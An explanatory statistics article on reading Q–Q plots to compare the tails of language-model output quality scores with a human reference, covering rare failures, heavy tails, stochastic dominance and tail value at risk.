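# Normal Q–Q plots for comparing the tails of model output quality with a human reference

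## How a Q–Q plot is made

A quantile–quantile plot, or Q–Q plot, is a graph for comparing two distributions. Each point pairs a quantile of one distribution with the same quantile of the other. Statisticians use the plot most often to check whether data follow the normal distribution, but it works just as well for comparing two sets of data. Researchers can use it to compare the quality of a language model's writing with that of human writing.

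Suppose a team has a thousand outputs from a model and a thousand human texts on similar tasks, each scored for quality from 0 to 100. The scores may come from a human rater or from a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's work. The team wants to know whether the two sets of scores differ, and where. Averages cannot show where, because the difference could be among the typical texts, the best or the worst. A Q–Q plot lines up both sets from worst to best and compares them at each step.

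### Quantiles and order statistics

The cumulative distribution function, F(q), gives the share of texts that score q or less. If 30% of the human texts score 62 or less, then F(62) = 0.3. The quantile function, Q(p), reverses this by turning a share p into a score, so the 0.3 quantile is 62. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.01 quantile, or 1st percentile, is the score that separates the lowest 1% of texts from the rest. Oldford's *Self-Calibrating Quantile–Quantile Plots* defines Q(p) as the smallest score y for which F(y) is at least p, which also covers distributions with jumps.

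Sorting a sample from lowest to highest gives its quantiles. The sorted values are called order statistics and written x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(n). In a sample of a thousand outputs, x(1) is the worst score and x(10) is roughly the 0.01 quantile. Francis Galton plotted sorted measurements against their ranks in 1875, and Oldford regards this graph as arguably the first Q–Q plot. Bell-shaped data produces an S-like curve on such a graph, and these curves are hard to tell apart by eye. Galton later replaced the ranks on the horizontal axis with normal quantiles, which straightens the curve into a line.

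The normal distribution is symmetric with a single peak, and is fully determined by its mean μ, which sets its centre, and its standard deviation σ, which sets its width. The standard normal distribution has μ = 0 and σ = 1. Half of it lies below 0, about 16% below −1, 2.3% below −2 and 0.13% below −3. Its 0.01 quantile is −2.33. Any other normal distribution is a shifted and stretched copy, so its p quantile equals μ + σz, where z is the p quantile of the standard normal. This is a straight line in z with intercept μ and slope σ, which is why normal data fall near a line on the plot.

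### A normal Q–Q plot from six scores

Suppose six outputs score 71, 64, 78, 32, 69 and 74. To draw their normal Q–Q plot, we sort the scores and give each a plotting position, which is the estimated share of the distribution at or below that score. We then look up the standard normal quantile for each position and plot the score against it.

| Rank i | Score | Plotting position (i − 0.5)/6 | Standard normal quantile |
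|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.083 | −1.38 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.250 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 69 | 0.417 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.583 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 74 | 0.750 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 78 | 0.917 | 1.38 |

The last column goes on the horizontal axis and the scores go on the vertical axis. The usual reference line passes through the first and third quartiles, which here are the points for scores 64 and 74. It crosses the vertical axis at 69 and rises by 7.4 score points for each unit of the normal quantile. Five of the six scores lie within two points of the line. The lowest score, plotted at −1.38, is 32, while the line there is at about 59.

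Subtracting 0.5 puts each score in the middle of its own sixth of the distribution. The plain fraction i/6 would give the highest score a share of 1, and the normal distribution has no finite value with all of its probability below it. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (Mackay, Richards and Jonathan, 2026) lists (i − 0.5)/n and i/(n + 1) as common choices and adds that the best one depends on the type of plot. The statistics language R uses (i − 3/8)/(n + 1/4) for ten values or fewer and (i − 0.5)/n for more, according to R Documentation's *ppoints* page. The small-sample rule approximates the average position of each ranked value in repeated normal samples. For the lowest of six values, it gives −1.28, and the true average is −1.27.

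Statisticians and engineers have long argued over these rules, but the choice visibly shifts only the outermost points sideways. With a thousand outputs, (i − 0.5)/n places the lowest score at −3.29, while i/(n + 1) places it at −3.09. For the tenth-lowest score, the positions are −2.35 and −2.33. Because the outermost points matter when looking for rare failures, both sets of scores should be plotted with the same rule.

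### The two-sample plot

A two-sample Q–Q plot compares model scores with human scores directly, without using the normal distribution. It plots the sorted model scores on the vertical axis against the sorted human scores on the horizontal axis. If six human texts score 61, 66, 70, 72, 75 and 80, the points are (61, 32), (66, 64), (70, 69), (72, 71), (75, 74) and (80, 78). The plot pairs scores by rank rather than by prompt, so the lowest model score is paired with the lowest human score even if the texts answer different prompts. The reference line is now the diagonal on which both scores are equal. Plotting positions are not needed when the samples are the same size.

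When the samples differ in size, the usual procedure is to keep every value of the smaller sample and interpolate the larger one, as *Quantile-Quantile Plot* describes in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Suppose there are four human texts, with scores 61, 68, 74 and 80. Their plotting positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The model's scores of 32 and 64 have positions 0.083 and 0.250. Since 0.125 is a quarter of the way from 0.083 to 0.250, the model quantile that matches the human score of 61 is 32 + 0.25 × (64 − 32) = 40. The same calculation gives 67.75, 71.75 and 77 for the other three.

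The plot no longer shows the score of 32 and instead shows a 40 that no output received. With larger samples, many more scores can be lost this way. If a team compares 10,000 outputs with 200 human texts under the (i − 0.5)/n rule, the lowest human score has position 0.0025, which falls halfway between the 25th and 26th lowest outputs. The 24 worst outputs then do not affect the plot at all. An alternative rule, (i − 1)/(n − 1), always pairs the two minimums. This keeps the worst output on the plot but compares the worst of 10,000 with the worst of 200, which is hardly fair.

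Both kinds of plot use the same construction, which Martin Wilk and Ramanathan Gnanadesikan of Bell Laboratories described in a 1968 *Biometrika* paper on probability plotting. For two distributions F and G, the plot pairs the quantile of F with the quantile of G at each share p between 0 and 1. Izenman (1978) explains in *Developments in Statistical Graphics 1960-1980* that either distribution may be theoretical or come from data. Two theoretical distributions give a smooth curve, data against a theoretical distribution give the ordinary probability plot, and data against data give the two-sample plot. Fisher (1983), in *Graphical Methods in Nonparametric Statistics*, traces the first use of the two-sample plot with independent samples to a 1905 paper by Lorenz.

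### The normal distribution as a common ruler

A third version shows both samples on a single normal Q–Q plot. The team plots the sorted model scores against standard normal quantiles in one colour and the sorted human scores in another, with the quantiles on the horizontal axis. Neither set has to be normal, because the quantiles only show how far into the tail each point lies. In the example with six scores in each sample, the model score at −1.38 is 32 and the human score is 61. The first point of the two-sample plot falls below the diagonal by the same gap of 29.

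In 1914 Allen Hazen had paper printed with grid lines at the normal quantiles. Water engineers used it in much the same way, comparing reservoirs and streams by plotting data from each on it.

The overlaid version has two advantages for comparing tails. It needs no interpolation, so it shows every output, including the 24 worst, which the two-sample plot omitted. It also shows the quantile level of each point; for example, a point at −2.33 is at the 1st percentile. On a two-sample plot, as NIST notes, the two coordinates of a point share a quantile level, but the reader can't tell which level it is. However, the overlaid version requires the reader to judge the gap between two curves instead of the distance from one line. Loy, Follett and Hofmann (2014), in *Variations of Q-Q Plots*, cite evidence that viewers tend to judge the shortest distance between a point and a line even when asked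 to judge the vertical distance. Where both curves fall steeply, the shortest distance between them can be much smaller than the vertical gap in quality.

The R package qqplotr, which Almeida, Loy and Hofmann present in *ggplot2 Compatible Quantile-Quantile Plots in R*, fits a separate normal distribution to each group by default. The model's scores and the human scores are then plotted on different horizontal scales, so a vertical gap no longer compares equal quantiles. Setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 for both groups fixes this. The normal distribution is a conventional choice, and Mackay and colleagues write that statisticians of extreme events often prefer the exponential because it accentuates differences in the upper tail. Failures in quality lie in the lower tail, so one would have to reverse the sign of the scores before using the exponential.

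### Histograms and P–P plots

A histogram, which sorts the scores into bins and draws a bar for each, is the more common picture of a distribution. In principle it holds the same information about shape as a curve of the quantiles, but its appearance depends on the bin width and how that width interacts with the sample size. The University of Texas handout *Probability Plots* gives this as a reason to prefer Q–Q plots. The tails are the hardest part to see in a histogram. If three outputs in a thousand fail badly and the fullest bin holds 200, the bar for the failures is at most 1.5% as tall as the highest one. *Statistical quality indicators for electron-density maps*, a crystallography paper, gives an example from real measurements. The histogram of the errors in a map lay very close to the normal curve, while a Q–Q plot of the same errors, with the reference line subtracted, showed the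 outliers far more clearly.

People often confuse the Q–Q plot with the P–P plot, or probability–probability plot. Each point on a P–P plot gives the cumulative probabilities of one score, which are the shares of the two samples at or below it. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and the curve starts at one corner and ends at the opposite one. Suppose ten of a thousand outputs score below 40 and no human text does. At a score of 40, the P–P plot has a point at 0 on the human axis and 0.01 on the model axis, almost in the corner. That point is the same whether the ten outputs scored 39 or 5, while on a Q–Q plot the two cases differ by 34 points of score.

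Fisher explains that a Q–Q plot is typically more sensitive than a P–P plot in the tails because, where data are sparse, a small change in the share p produces a large change in the quantile. In the centre, the P–P plot is usually more sensitive. Fisher compared psychological test scores of 25 patients with fast-progressing cancer and 22 with slow-progressing cancer. The Q–Q plot was close to a straight line, while the P–P plot showed a striking difference in the middle, though Fisher warned that samples of this size support only weak conclusions. SAS Institute's *Comparison of P-P Plots and Q-Q Plots* (1999) points out that a Q–Q plot stays straight when one set of scores is a shifted or stretched copy of the other, whereas a P–P plot may bend. A P–P plot is well suited to studying typical quality, but not rare failures.

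### An informal check

The NIST handbook lists four questions that a Q–Q plot answers:

- Do the two data sets come from populations with a common distribution?
- Do they have common location and scale, that is, the same centre and the same spread?
- Do their distributions have similar shapes?
- Do they have similar tail behaviour?

The reader judges the answers from the position and bend of the points relative to the line. The plot alone does not show how much the points would move if the team drew new samples. Oldford shows ten normal Q–Q plots of 25 values each, all from the same standard normal distribution, and the points stray from the line by quite different amounts. Oldford therefore calls the plot an informal visual test. A confidence band helps the reader judge this variation by marking the region within which the points should fall if the two distributions are the same. According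 to R Documentation's *Quantile-Quantile Plots*, R draws a band on a two-sample plot only when the user requests it.

A formal significance test can detect that two distributions differ but doesn't show how, so the analyst has to draw the plot anyway. Loy and colleagues make this point about tests for normality. They studied the lineup, a method that uses plots as a test. The analyst hides the plot of the real data among plots of data simulated under the assumption of no difference, then asks people who have not seen it to pick the odd one out. If they pick the real plot much more often than they would by guessing, that is evidence of a difference. In trials with 674 online participants, lineups detected non-normal data more often than the traditional tests did.

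The result depends on the distribution used to simulate the plots. In one case, all 33 viewers picked out the real data when the simulated samples were standard normal, but only 3 of 27 did when the simulated samples had the same spread as the data. For model and human scores, a team could make the decoy plots by randomly shuffling the labels "model" and "human" and redrawing the two-sample plot each time, provided the texts are independent of one another.

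## Reading location, scale, skew and tail weight from the plot

In a two-sample plot, a difference in location moves the points above or below the diagonal, a difference in scale makes them follow a steeper or flatter line, and a difference in skew or tail weight makes them bend. The model's scores are on the vertical axis and both axes run from low to high, so the worst outputs are at the left end. If the left end drops below the line, the worst outputs are worse than expected.

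### Straight lines

Suppose that multiplying every human score by a positive number b and then adding a would reproduce the distribution of the model's scores. This operation keeps the scores in order, so every quantile moves in the same way:

Q_M(p) = a + b · Q_H(p)

If the points lie on a line with slope b and intercept a, then Q_M(p) = a + b·Q_H(p), where Q_M and Q_H are the quantile functions of the model and human scores. Subtracting this equation at one share p from the equation at another removes a, so the distance between any two model quantiles is b times the distance between the same two human quantiles. The slope is therefore the relative scale. With b = 1.4, the model's scores are 40% more spread out than the human scores.

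The intercept is less useful by itself, because it is the model score that the line pairs with a human score of 0, usually far outside the data. Setting p = 0.5 gives the difference in medians:

Q_M(0.5) − Q_H(0.5) = a + (b − 1) · Q_H(0.5)

In a pure shift, b is 1 and the difference is a. A model that is 5 points worse at every quantile gives a line parallel to the diagonal and 5 points below it. In a pure change of spread, the medians agree, so the line crosses the diagonal at the common median. If that median is 70 and b is 1.4, the intercept is −28, even though the typical texts are equally good. The normal Q–Q plot avoids this problem because its horizontal axis has a median of 0, so the line's intercept is the median score.

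The gap at any other quantile has two parts:

Q_M(p) − Q_H(p) = difference in medians + (b − 1) · (Q_H(p) − Q_H(0.5))

In the lower tail the last bracket is negative, so a wider spread lowers the model's quantiles. Suppose human scores are normal with a median of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and model scores are normal with a median of 72 and a standard deviation of 7. The 1st percentile of the human scores is 58.4, which is 11.6 below their median. The gap there is 2 − 0.4 × 11.6, or about −2.7 points. The line crosses the diagonal at 65, and the model is worse at every quantile below that, which covers the lowest 16% of texts. The model's typical text is better than the human one, but its failures are worse because its scores are more spread out, even though both distributions have normal tails.

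Real data often fit neither pattern. In NIST's example plot, one batch of ceramic strength measurements is higher than the other, but the difference grows between values of 525 and 625 and then shrinks again, which no single shift and stretch can produce.

### Bends

A difference in skew bends the points into a bow. If the model's scores have a longer tail towards low values than the human scores, the curve is steep on the left and flattens towards the right, so both ends lie below a straight line through the middle. Oldford calls this shape a frown, and the shape for a long tail of high values a smile.

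Oldford and University of Virginia Library's *Understanding QQ Plots* both illustrate skew with the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has its long tail on the high side. Reversing it puts the long tail among the low scores. With a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, the reversed distribution has a 1st percentile of 53.0, a median of 71.3 and a 99th percentile of 75.9. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has 58.4, 70 and 81.6, so a model with the skewed scores is better in the middle and worse at both ends.

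With heavier tails, the left end falls below the line and the right end rises above it. With lighter tails, the reverse happens. The left end therefore looks much the same whether the model's scores are skewed towards failure or heavy-tailed on both sides, so readers need the right end to tell the two cases apart.

Names for these shapes can mislead. In *Quantile-Quantile (Q-Q) Plot*, the R Documentation page for a function in the EnvStats package, an "S-shaped" plot means that the distribution on the vertical axis has shorter tails, but many readers would also call the opposite curve an S. The directions also depend on the axes. R Documentation lists an option to put the data on the horizontal axis of a normal Q–Q plot, which places a heavy lower tail above the line.

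*Centre-free kurtosis orderings for asymmetric distributions* (Eberl and Klar, 2022) builds on Oja's 1981 work to give exact conditions for location, scale, skew and tail weight. The conditions use D(x), the height of the Q–Q curve above the diagonal at the human score x. They assume smooth distributions, so a plot of real scores can only show approximately whether they hold.

| Model scores compared with human scores | Condition on D(x) | Appearance |
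|---|---|---|
| Higher location | Never negative | Curve on or above the diagonal |
| Wider spread | Never decreases | Slope of at least 1 everywhere |
| More skewed towards high values | Convex | Smile |
| Heavier tails | Third derivative never negative | Any change of bend is from frown to smile, left to right |

Reversing the first condition gives a model that is worse throughout, and reversing the third gives one that is more skewed towards low values. Many pairs of distributions meet none of the conditions.

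The condition for tail weight is also not transitive. Model A can have heavier tails than the human scores, and model B heavier tails than model A, without B having heavier tails than the human scores. Eberl and Klar give an example of three distributions in which each has heavier tails than the one before and the first has heavier tails than the last. They trace the problem to skew, which interferes with the comparison of tail weight, and prove that the condition is transitive for symmetric distributions. A team with several models should therefore plot each one against the human scores instead of inferring the result from comparisons between models.

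### A heavy tail with the same mean and standard deviation

Tail weight is the hardest of the four properties to read, because a heavy-tailed model can look better than the reference over most of the lower half of its distribution. The Student t distribution, for example, is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails become heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. *VaR-x*, by Huisman, Koedijk and Pownall, fits it to financial returns and gives its variance as ν/(ν − 2). With ν = 3 the variance is 3, so dividing every value by √3 gives a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the standard normal.

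In the table, the normal distribution represents human quality and the rescaled t distribution represents model quality. The last two columns show both as scores with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Percentile | Normal quantile | Rescaled t quantile | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | −0.67 | −0.44 | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| 5th | −1.645 | −1.36 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| 1st | −2.33 | −2.62 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
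| 0.1th | −3.09 | −5.90 | 54.5 | 40.5 |

At the 5th percentile the model scores 1.4 points higher than the human reference, but at the 0.1th it scores 14 points lower. The curve crosses the diagonal near the 1.8th percentile, at a score of about 59.5. The model produces fewer moderately poor texts, with 9% of its outputs scoring below 65 compared with 16% of the human texts. But 3 in a thousand of its outputs score below 50, about a hundred times the human rate of 3 in a hundred thousand. A team that checked only the mean, the standard deviation and the 5th percentile would miss this problem.

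The usual statistical term for this kind of difference is kurtosis. Balanda and MacGillivray, whom Eberl and Klar quote, describe an increase in kurtosis as a movement of probability from the "shoulders" of a distribution into its centre and tails. The model's advantage at the 5th percentile comes from the thinner shoulders of its distribution.

Financial returns show the same pattern. Huisman and colleagues studied 486 two-week returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares between 1980 and 1998, excluding the October 1987 crash. The normal distribution overstated losses at moderate probability levels and understated them further into the tail.

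A changing spread can produce this shape. Taleb (2014), in *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes*, takes a normal distribution and lets its standard deviation vary a little. Values within about 0.66 standard deviations of the mean and values more than about 2.13 away become more common, while those in between become rarer. Pooled quality scores could behave this way if a model's scores varied little on some kinds of task and widely on others, even if the scores for each kind were normal.

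Kurtosis is a poor substitute for the plot for judging tail weight. The usual measure depends on the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, which is infinite for a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A sample always gives a finite value, but a few extreme scores determine it. The plot uses quantiles, which remain well defined for this distribution.

### Patterns that resemble a heavy tail

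Several other causes can move the left end of the plot away from the line, and they call for different remedies.

In a true heavy tail, the points leave the line gradually and the curve keeps getting steeper, with no single score separating ordinary outputs from failures. In the t example, the model's score falls 1.9 points for each one-point drop in the human score between the 5th and 1st percentiles. Between the 1st and 0.1th percentiles, the ratio is 4.3.

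A small second group of failures, such as outputs cut off halfway, produces a step. The points follow the line down to the quantile that matches the group's share of outputs, drop steeply, and then flatten among the failures. Oldford explains that flat stretches mark places where scores are concentrated. One of Oldford's examples, a normal Q–Q plot of average rainfall in 70 mostly US cities, has two such concentrations that separate just before the first quartile. The step in that plot was convincing because none of the five simulated normal samples that Oldford drew over the data had a similar break.

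In SAS's *Interpretation of Quantile-Quantile and Probability Plots*, a plot on which all but a few points fall on a line is a sign of outliers. In a small sample, however, a heavy tail can look the same. Among a thousand outputs from the t example, only about three would score below 50, probably with wide gaps between them. The plot cannot show whether they are accidents, the start of a heavy tail or members of a small group. Reading the outputs may show which. If all three failed for the same reason, a separate group is the more likely explanation.

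A truncated range has the opposite effect on the end that it cuts off. If scores cannot fall below some floor, the left end flattens and lies above the line. Oldford's example is water storage in a reservoir, which cannot be negative and so must have a shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. A ceiling flattens the right end and is easier to misread, because it can make the whole plot resemble the frown-shaped curve of a skewed distribution even when the lower half is straight. Rating scales often have such limits, and their rounding also makes the points form steps.

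### When human scores are not normal either

A curve on a normal Q–Q plot shows that the scores are not normally distributed, which is not a fault in itself. Suppose human texts are scored out of 100 and the points they lose follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15. The median score is then 89.6, the 1st percentile is 30.9, and the normal Q–Q plot has a pronounced frown. If the model's scores have the same distribution, their plot has the same frown, but the model fails no more often or more badly than people do. On the two-sample plot, the points lie on the diagonal.

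A straight normal plot can be just as misleading. Suppose the human scores are spread evenly between 60 and 80, perhaps because an editor removed the weak texts, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5.8. A model whose scores are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation gives a straight normal plot. But its 0.1th percentile is 52.2, while no human text scores below 60, so the left end of the two-sample plot lies well below the diagonal.

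A two-sample plot shows the tail weight of one sample relative to the other. Oldford compares the body temperatures of two beavers and finds that the second has shorter tails than the first. The plot doesn't show whether either animal's temperatures have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but that question is secondary when comparing model and human quality.

On the overlaid normal plot, a line fitted to the human scores can serve as a guide for both sets. Fitting a separate line to each set would hide differences in location and scale.

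### Which line to draw

A point below the diagonal y = x means the model's score is lower than the human score at that quantile, whatever the cause.

The EnvStats source file *R/qqLine.R* shows how to calculate a line through the first and third quartiles for two samples. The slope is the interquartile range of the scores on the vertical axis divided by that of the scores on the horizontal axis, and the intercept makes the line pass through both quartile points. The line therefore accounts for differences in location and scale between the middle halves of the samples. Departures from it show only that the tails do not continue the pattern of the middle.

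The same point can be above one line and below the other. In the t example, the quartile line has a slope of 0.65 because the middle of the t distribution is narrower than that of the normal. At the 5th percentile, the model's score of 63.2 is below the quartile line, which is at 64.6, but above the human score of 61.8. The model is therefore better than the human texts at this quantile but worse than its own middle half would suggest. At the 0.1th percentile, the failure is visible against both lines, with the model's score 14 points below the diagonal and 19 below the quartile line.

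The quartile line can also hide a problem. For the model with a median of 72 and a standard deviation of 7, every point lies on the quartile line, although the 1st percentile is 2.7 points worse than the human one. The diagonal should therefore be the main reference for judging whether the model's failures are worse. The quartile line can then show whether a wider spread is enough to explain the worse failures.

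When the user asks for a line, EnvStats by default fits one by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared vertical distances from the points. A bad failure pulls this line towards itself. In the earlier two-sample plot of six pairs of scores, the output that scored 32 is 29 points below the diagonal and 26 below the quartile line, but only 11.5 below the least-squares line. The least-squares line also passes 7 points above the best output, even though nothing was wrong with that output.

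Estimating the spread from the standard deviation causes similar trouble. Loy and colleagues showed viewers a sample from a t distribution among normal samples whose spread matched its interquartile range, and 23 of 26 viewers picked it out. The Shapiro–Wilk normality test gave no evidence against normality for the same data (p = 0.23). They suggest that normality tests lose power because extreme values inflate the standard deviation. They redrew the plots using the standard deviation and judged that the sample no longer stood out, but they did not try this version on viewers.

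Another option is to plot the difference between the two quantiles against their average, which turns the diagonal into a horizontal line at zero. The EnvStats manual recommends this version because people find it easier to judge distances from a horizontal line. However, Loy and colleagues got worse results with a similar plot, which subtracts the reference line from a normal Q–Q plot. Viewers' choices led to rejecting normality in 24 of 48 lineups with the subtracted version, and in 29 with an ordinary Q–Q plot that had a confidence band. All the samples came from t distributions, so every rejection was correct. The subtracted version magnified small departures in the middle of the distribution, and viewers often chose a plot because points there lay outside the band. A team that uses the difference plot to read off gaps in score should keep the ordinary plot beside it.

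## Rare failures that leave the average almost unchanged

A rare failure is an output far below a model's usual quality that occurs in a small share of cases, such as one in a hundred or fewer. It has a frequency, ε, which is the share of outputs that fail, and a depth, d, which is how far the average failed output scores below the average ordinary one. If ordinary outputs average μ, the average of all outputs is

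(1 − ε) · μ + ε · (μ − d) = μ − ε · d

Failures lower the average by their frequency times their average shortfall. If one output in a hundred falls 30 points short, the average drops by 0.3 points. It drops by the same amount if every output is 0.3 points worse, which nobody would notice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

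Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as editing files or managing databases. They measure separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows when it does, from 0.25 for low severity to 1 for high. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the two. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one with a low-severity violation in 4%, and only the separate figures distinguish them. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide the rare failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the other 1%.

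An error rate counts failures but doesn't measure how severe they are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) found two models with the same error rate, 0.586, but different distributions of severity.

### One failure in a hundred

Suppose human scores follow the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), where the two numbers are the mean and standard deviation. The model's scores follow the same distribution 99% of the time and N(−6, 1) the other 1%. On the earlier scale, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, the failures have a mean of 40.

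The model's mean is −0.06 and its median is −0.013. Its variance is 1 + ε(1 − ε)d², or 1.356, so its standard deviation is 1.165. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 human texts, the standard error of the difference in means is √((1.356 + 1)/1000), or 0.0485. The expected z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is about −1.24. Only about a quarter of such comparisons would cross the usual significance threshold of 1.96 in either direction, and a team would need about 5,100 texts on each side to raise the chance to 80%.

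The lower quantiles are very different.

| Percentile | Human score | Model score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10th | −1.28 | −1.34 | −0.05 |
| 5th | −1.64 | −1.75 | −0.10 |
| 2nd | −2.05 | −2.32 | −0.27 |
| 1st | −2.33 | −3.70 | −1.37 |
| 0.5th | −2.58 | −6.00 | −3.42 |

A sample of 1,000 outputs contains about ten failures, usually between 4 and 16. If there are ten, they are the ten leftmost points on the normal Q–Q plot, from −3.29 to −2.35 on the horizontal axis. Their scores run from about −7.5 to about −4.5, while a line fitted to the human scores runs from −3.3 to −2.3 over the same positions. The next point, the worst ordinary output, scores about −3.2, so a vertical gap of more than one standard deviation separates the failures from the other outputs.

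The points just to the right of the gap also lie a little below the line, although those outputs are ordinary. The failures occupy the lowest 1% of ranks, so every ordinary output ranks higher than it would without them. The model's 2nd percentile is therefore almost the same as the human 1st percentile. This effect fades quickly, and from about the 50th-lowest output onwards the points are within 0.1 of the line.

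The two-sample plot has the same shape at its lower left. The true curve is nearly vertical at the 1st percentile, where the model's score falls about 38 points for each one-point fall in the human score. By the 0.1th percentile, the ratio is only about 2. This steep drop followed by a gentler slope indicates a separate group of low scores rather than a heavy tail.

The model's 1st percentile, −3.70, lies in the gap between the two groups, where few of its outputs score. In a real sample, the tenth-lowest score would be about −3.2 if nine outputs failed and about −5.7 if fifteen did. Looking at the whole group of low points is safer than relying on one percentile.

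### Changing the frequency and the depth

If the 1% of failures centre on −2 instead of −6, they barely show on the plot. The model's 1st percentile is then −2.46, which is 0.14 below the human one. With 1,000 texts on each side, chance alone typically moves the difference between two 1st percentiles by about 0.17. About 23 of every 1,000 human texts score below −2, compared with about 28 of the model's. When the failures centre on −6, the model scores below −4 about 300 times as often as people do.

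A model can also have a lower average and no tail problem. If all of its scores shift down by 0.3, they follow N(−0.3, 1), and the whole line of points moves down by 0.3. The expected z-score is −6.7, so a comparison of averages would almost certainly find a difference. Yet only about one output in 10,000 scores below −4, compared with one in a hundred for the model with rare failures. A team that relied on averages would reject this model and probably accept the other.

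All four models in the next table have a mean of −0.06. The last column gives the average of the worst 1% of scores.

| Scores | Standard deviation | 1st percentile | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference (mean 0) | 1.00 | −2.33 | −2.67 |
| All outputs 0.06 lower | 1.00 | −2.39 | −2.73 |
| 3% of outputs 2 lower | 1.06 | −2.73 | −3.23 |
| 1% of outputs 6 lower | 1.16 | −3.70 | −6.01 |
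| 0.5% of outputs 12 lower | 1.31 | −2.57 | −7.45 |

The 1st percentile of the last model looks better than those of the two models above it because fewer than 1% of its outputs fail. The average of the worst 1% includes those failures, and the model ranks lowest on that measure.

The standard deviation rises as the failures get worse, but it doesn't show where the extra spread comes from. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the central example has a 0.5th percentile of −3.06, while the example's actual 0.5th percentile is −6.

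Failures can also be severe enough to dominate the average. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times to write a script that estimates the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. They measured each script's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome, so the bad tail here is the upper one. Two scripts had errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, and three others had errors of 3, 1,160 and 2,573. Eight did about as well as middle-ranking human experts. The scripts that ran had an average error of about 19 billion, which describes none of them well. The median script is not among the five extreme cases. These failures were not rare, but on a scale with no upper limit, even one failure this severe in a thousand scripts would dominate the average. Rare failures leave the average almost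 unchanged only when their frequency multiplied by their severity is small.

Three of the twenty scripts did not run, so they have no error to plot. A team comparing quality scores has to give such outputs a low score or report them separately, because the plot would otherwise omit the worst failures.

### Dominance and tail value at risk

First-order stochastic dominance summarizes the same quantiles that a Q–Q plot shows. One distribution dominates another if its quantile is at least as high at every share p. On the two-sample plot, the human scores dominate the model's if the curve never rises above the diagonal. This holds in the central example, but it would also hold if every model output were slightly worse. Dominance therefore shows the direction of the difference, but not its size or where in the distribution it occurs.

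Many curves cross the diagonal, and then neither side dominates. Second-order dominance settles some of these cases by comparing averages of the worst outputs. The tail value at risk at level p is the average of the worst share p of scores:

TVaR(p) = (1/p) · ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt

Tail value at risk is also called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. One distribution dominates another at second order if its tail value at risk is at least as high for every p. Anyone who prefers higher scores would choose a first-order dominant distribution, and anyone who also dislikes risk would choose a second-order dominant one. At p = 1 the tail value at risk is the mean, so a distribution with a lower mean can never dominate.

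Suppose human scores are normal with mean 70 and standard deviation 5, and model scores are normal with mean 70 and standard deviation 7. The model's best outputs are better and its worst are worse, so neither distribution dominates the other at first order. But if we average only the lowest-scoring fraction of each, the model's average is lower for every fraction below 1, so the human scores dominate at second order. For the lowest 1%, the average is 51.3 for the model and 56.7 for the humans.

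The comparison between the heavy-tailed t distribution from the previous section and the human reference remains undecided. The t distribution's worst 1% of scores average 49.8, well below the human 56.7, but its worst half averages 66.8, slightly above the human 66.0. A team would have to decide whether the worst 1% or the worst half matters more.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) measure how far dominance fails in such cases. Their violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap between the models' quantiles that comes from levels where the supposedly better model is worse. It is 0 for full dominance and 1 for dominance in the opposite direction. For second-order dominance, they apply the same ratio to the running integral of the quantiles.

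This relaxation can let a model with a bad tail pass. The earlier model has a median of 72 and a standard deviation of 7, while the human scores have a median of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The model's lowest 16% of outputs are worse than the lowest 16% of human texts, but its first-order violation ratio is only 0.04. Nitsure and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and the model would count as almost dominating the human texts under all three. The second-order ratio is even lower, about 0.01, because the integral is small at low levels and grows as the better outputs accumulate.

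They also warn against ranking models by the mean minus the standard deviation, because the ranking can contradict dominance. Suppose a model matches human scores 99% of the time and produces brilliant outputs, centred on +6, in the other 1%. It is better than the human reference at every quantile, but its mean minus its standard deviation is −1.10, which is lower than the human reference's −1.

### Rankings by the tail and by wins

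In their main experiment, Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 language models from 2023 on 5,000 instructions. Eight automatic metrics scored each output against an expected answer. The researchers converted each metric's scores to percentiles among the outputs of all models and combined the eight percentiles into one score. They then ranked the models by dominance and by mean win rate, a leaderboard measure that counts wins over other models and ignores the margins.

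Flan-T5 ranked 6th by mean win rate and 12th by second-order dominance. StableLM fell from 8th to 11th. No other model moved by more than two places, and the same model came first under both methods. Second-order dominance also ranked Flan-T5 low, at 11th, when the scores were based on ChatGPT's judgements, which suggests that its low rank did not come only from the automatic metrics.

The researchers say the difference arises because win rates do not account for fat lower tails. But Flan-T5 was already 11th by first-order dominance, and the second-order comparison, which gives more weight to poor outputs, lowered it by only one more place. Most of the change came from comparing whole distributions instead of counting wins, so Flan-T5's weakness may not have been confined to rare failures.

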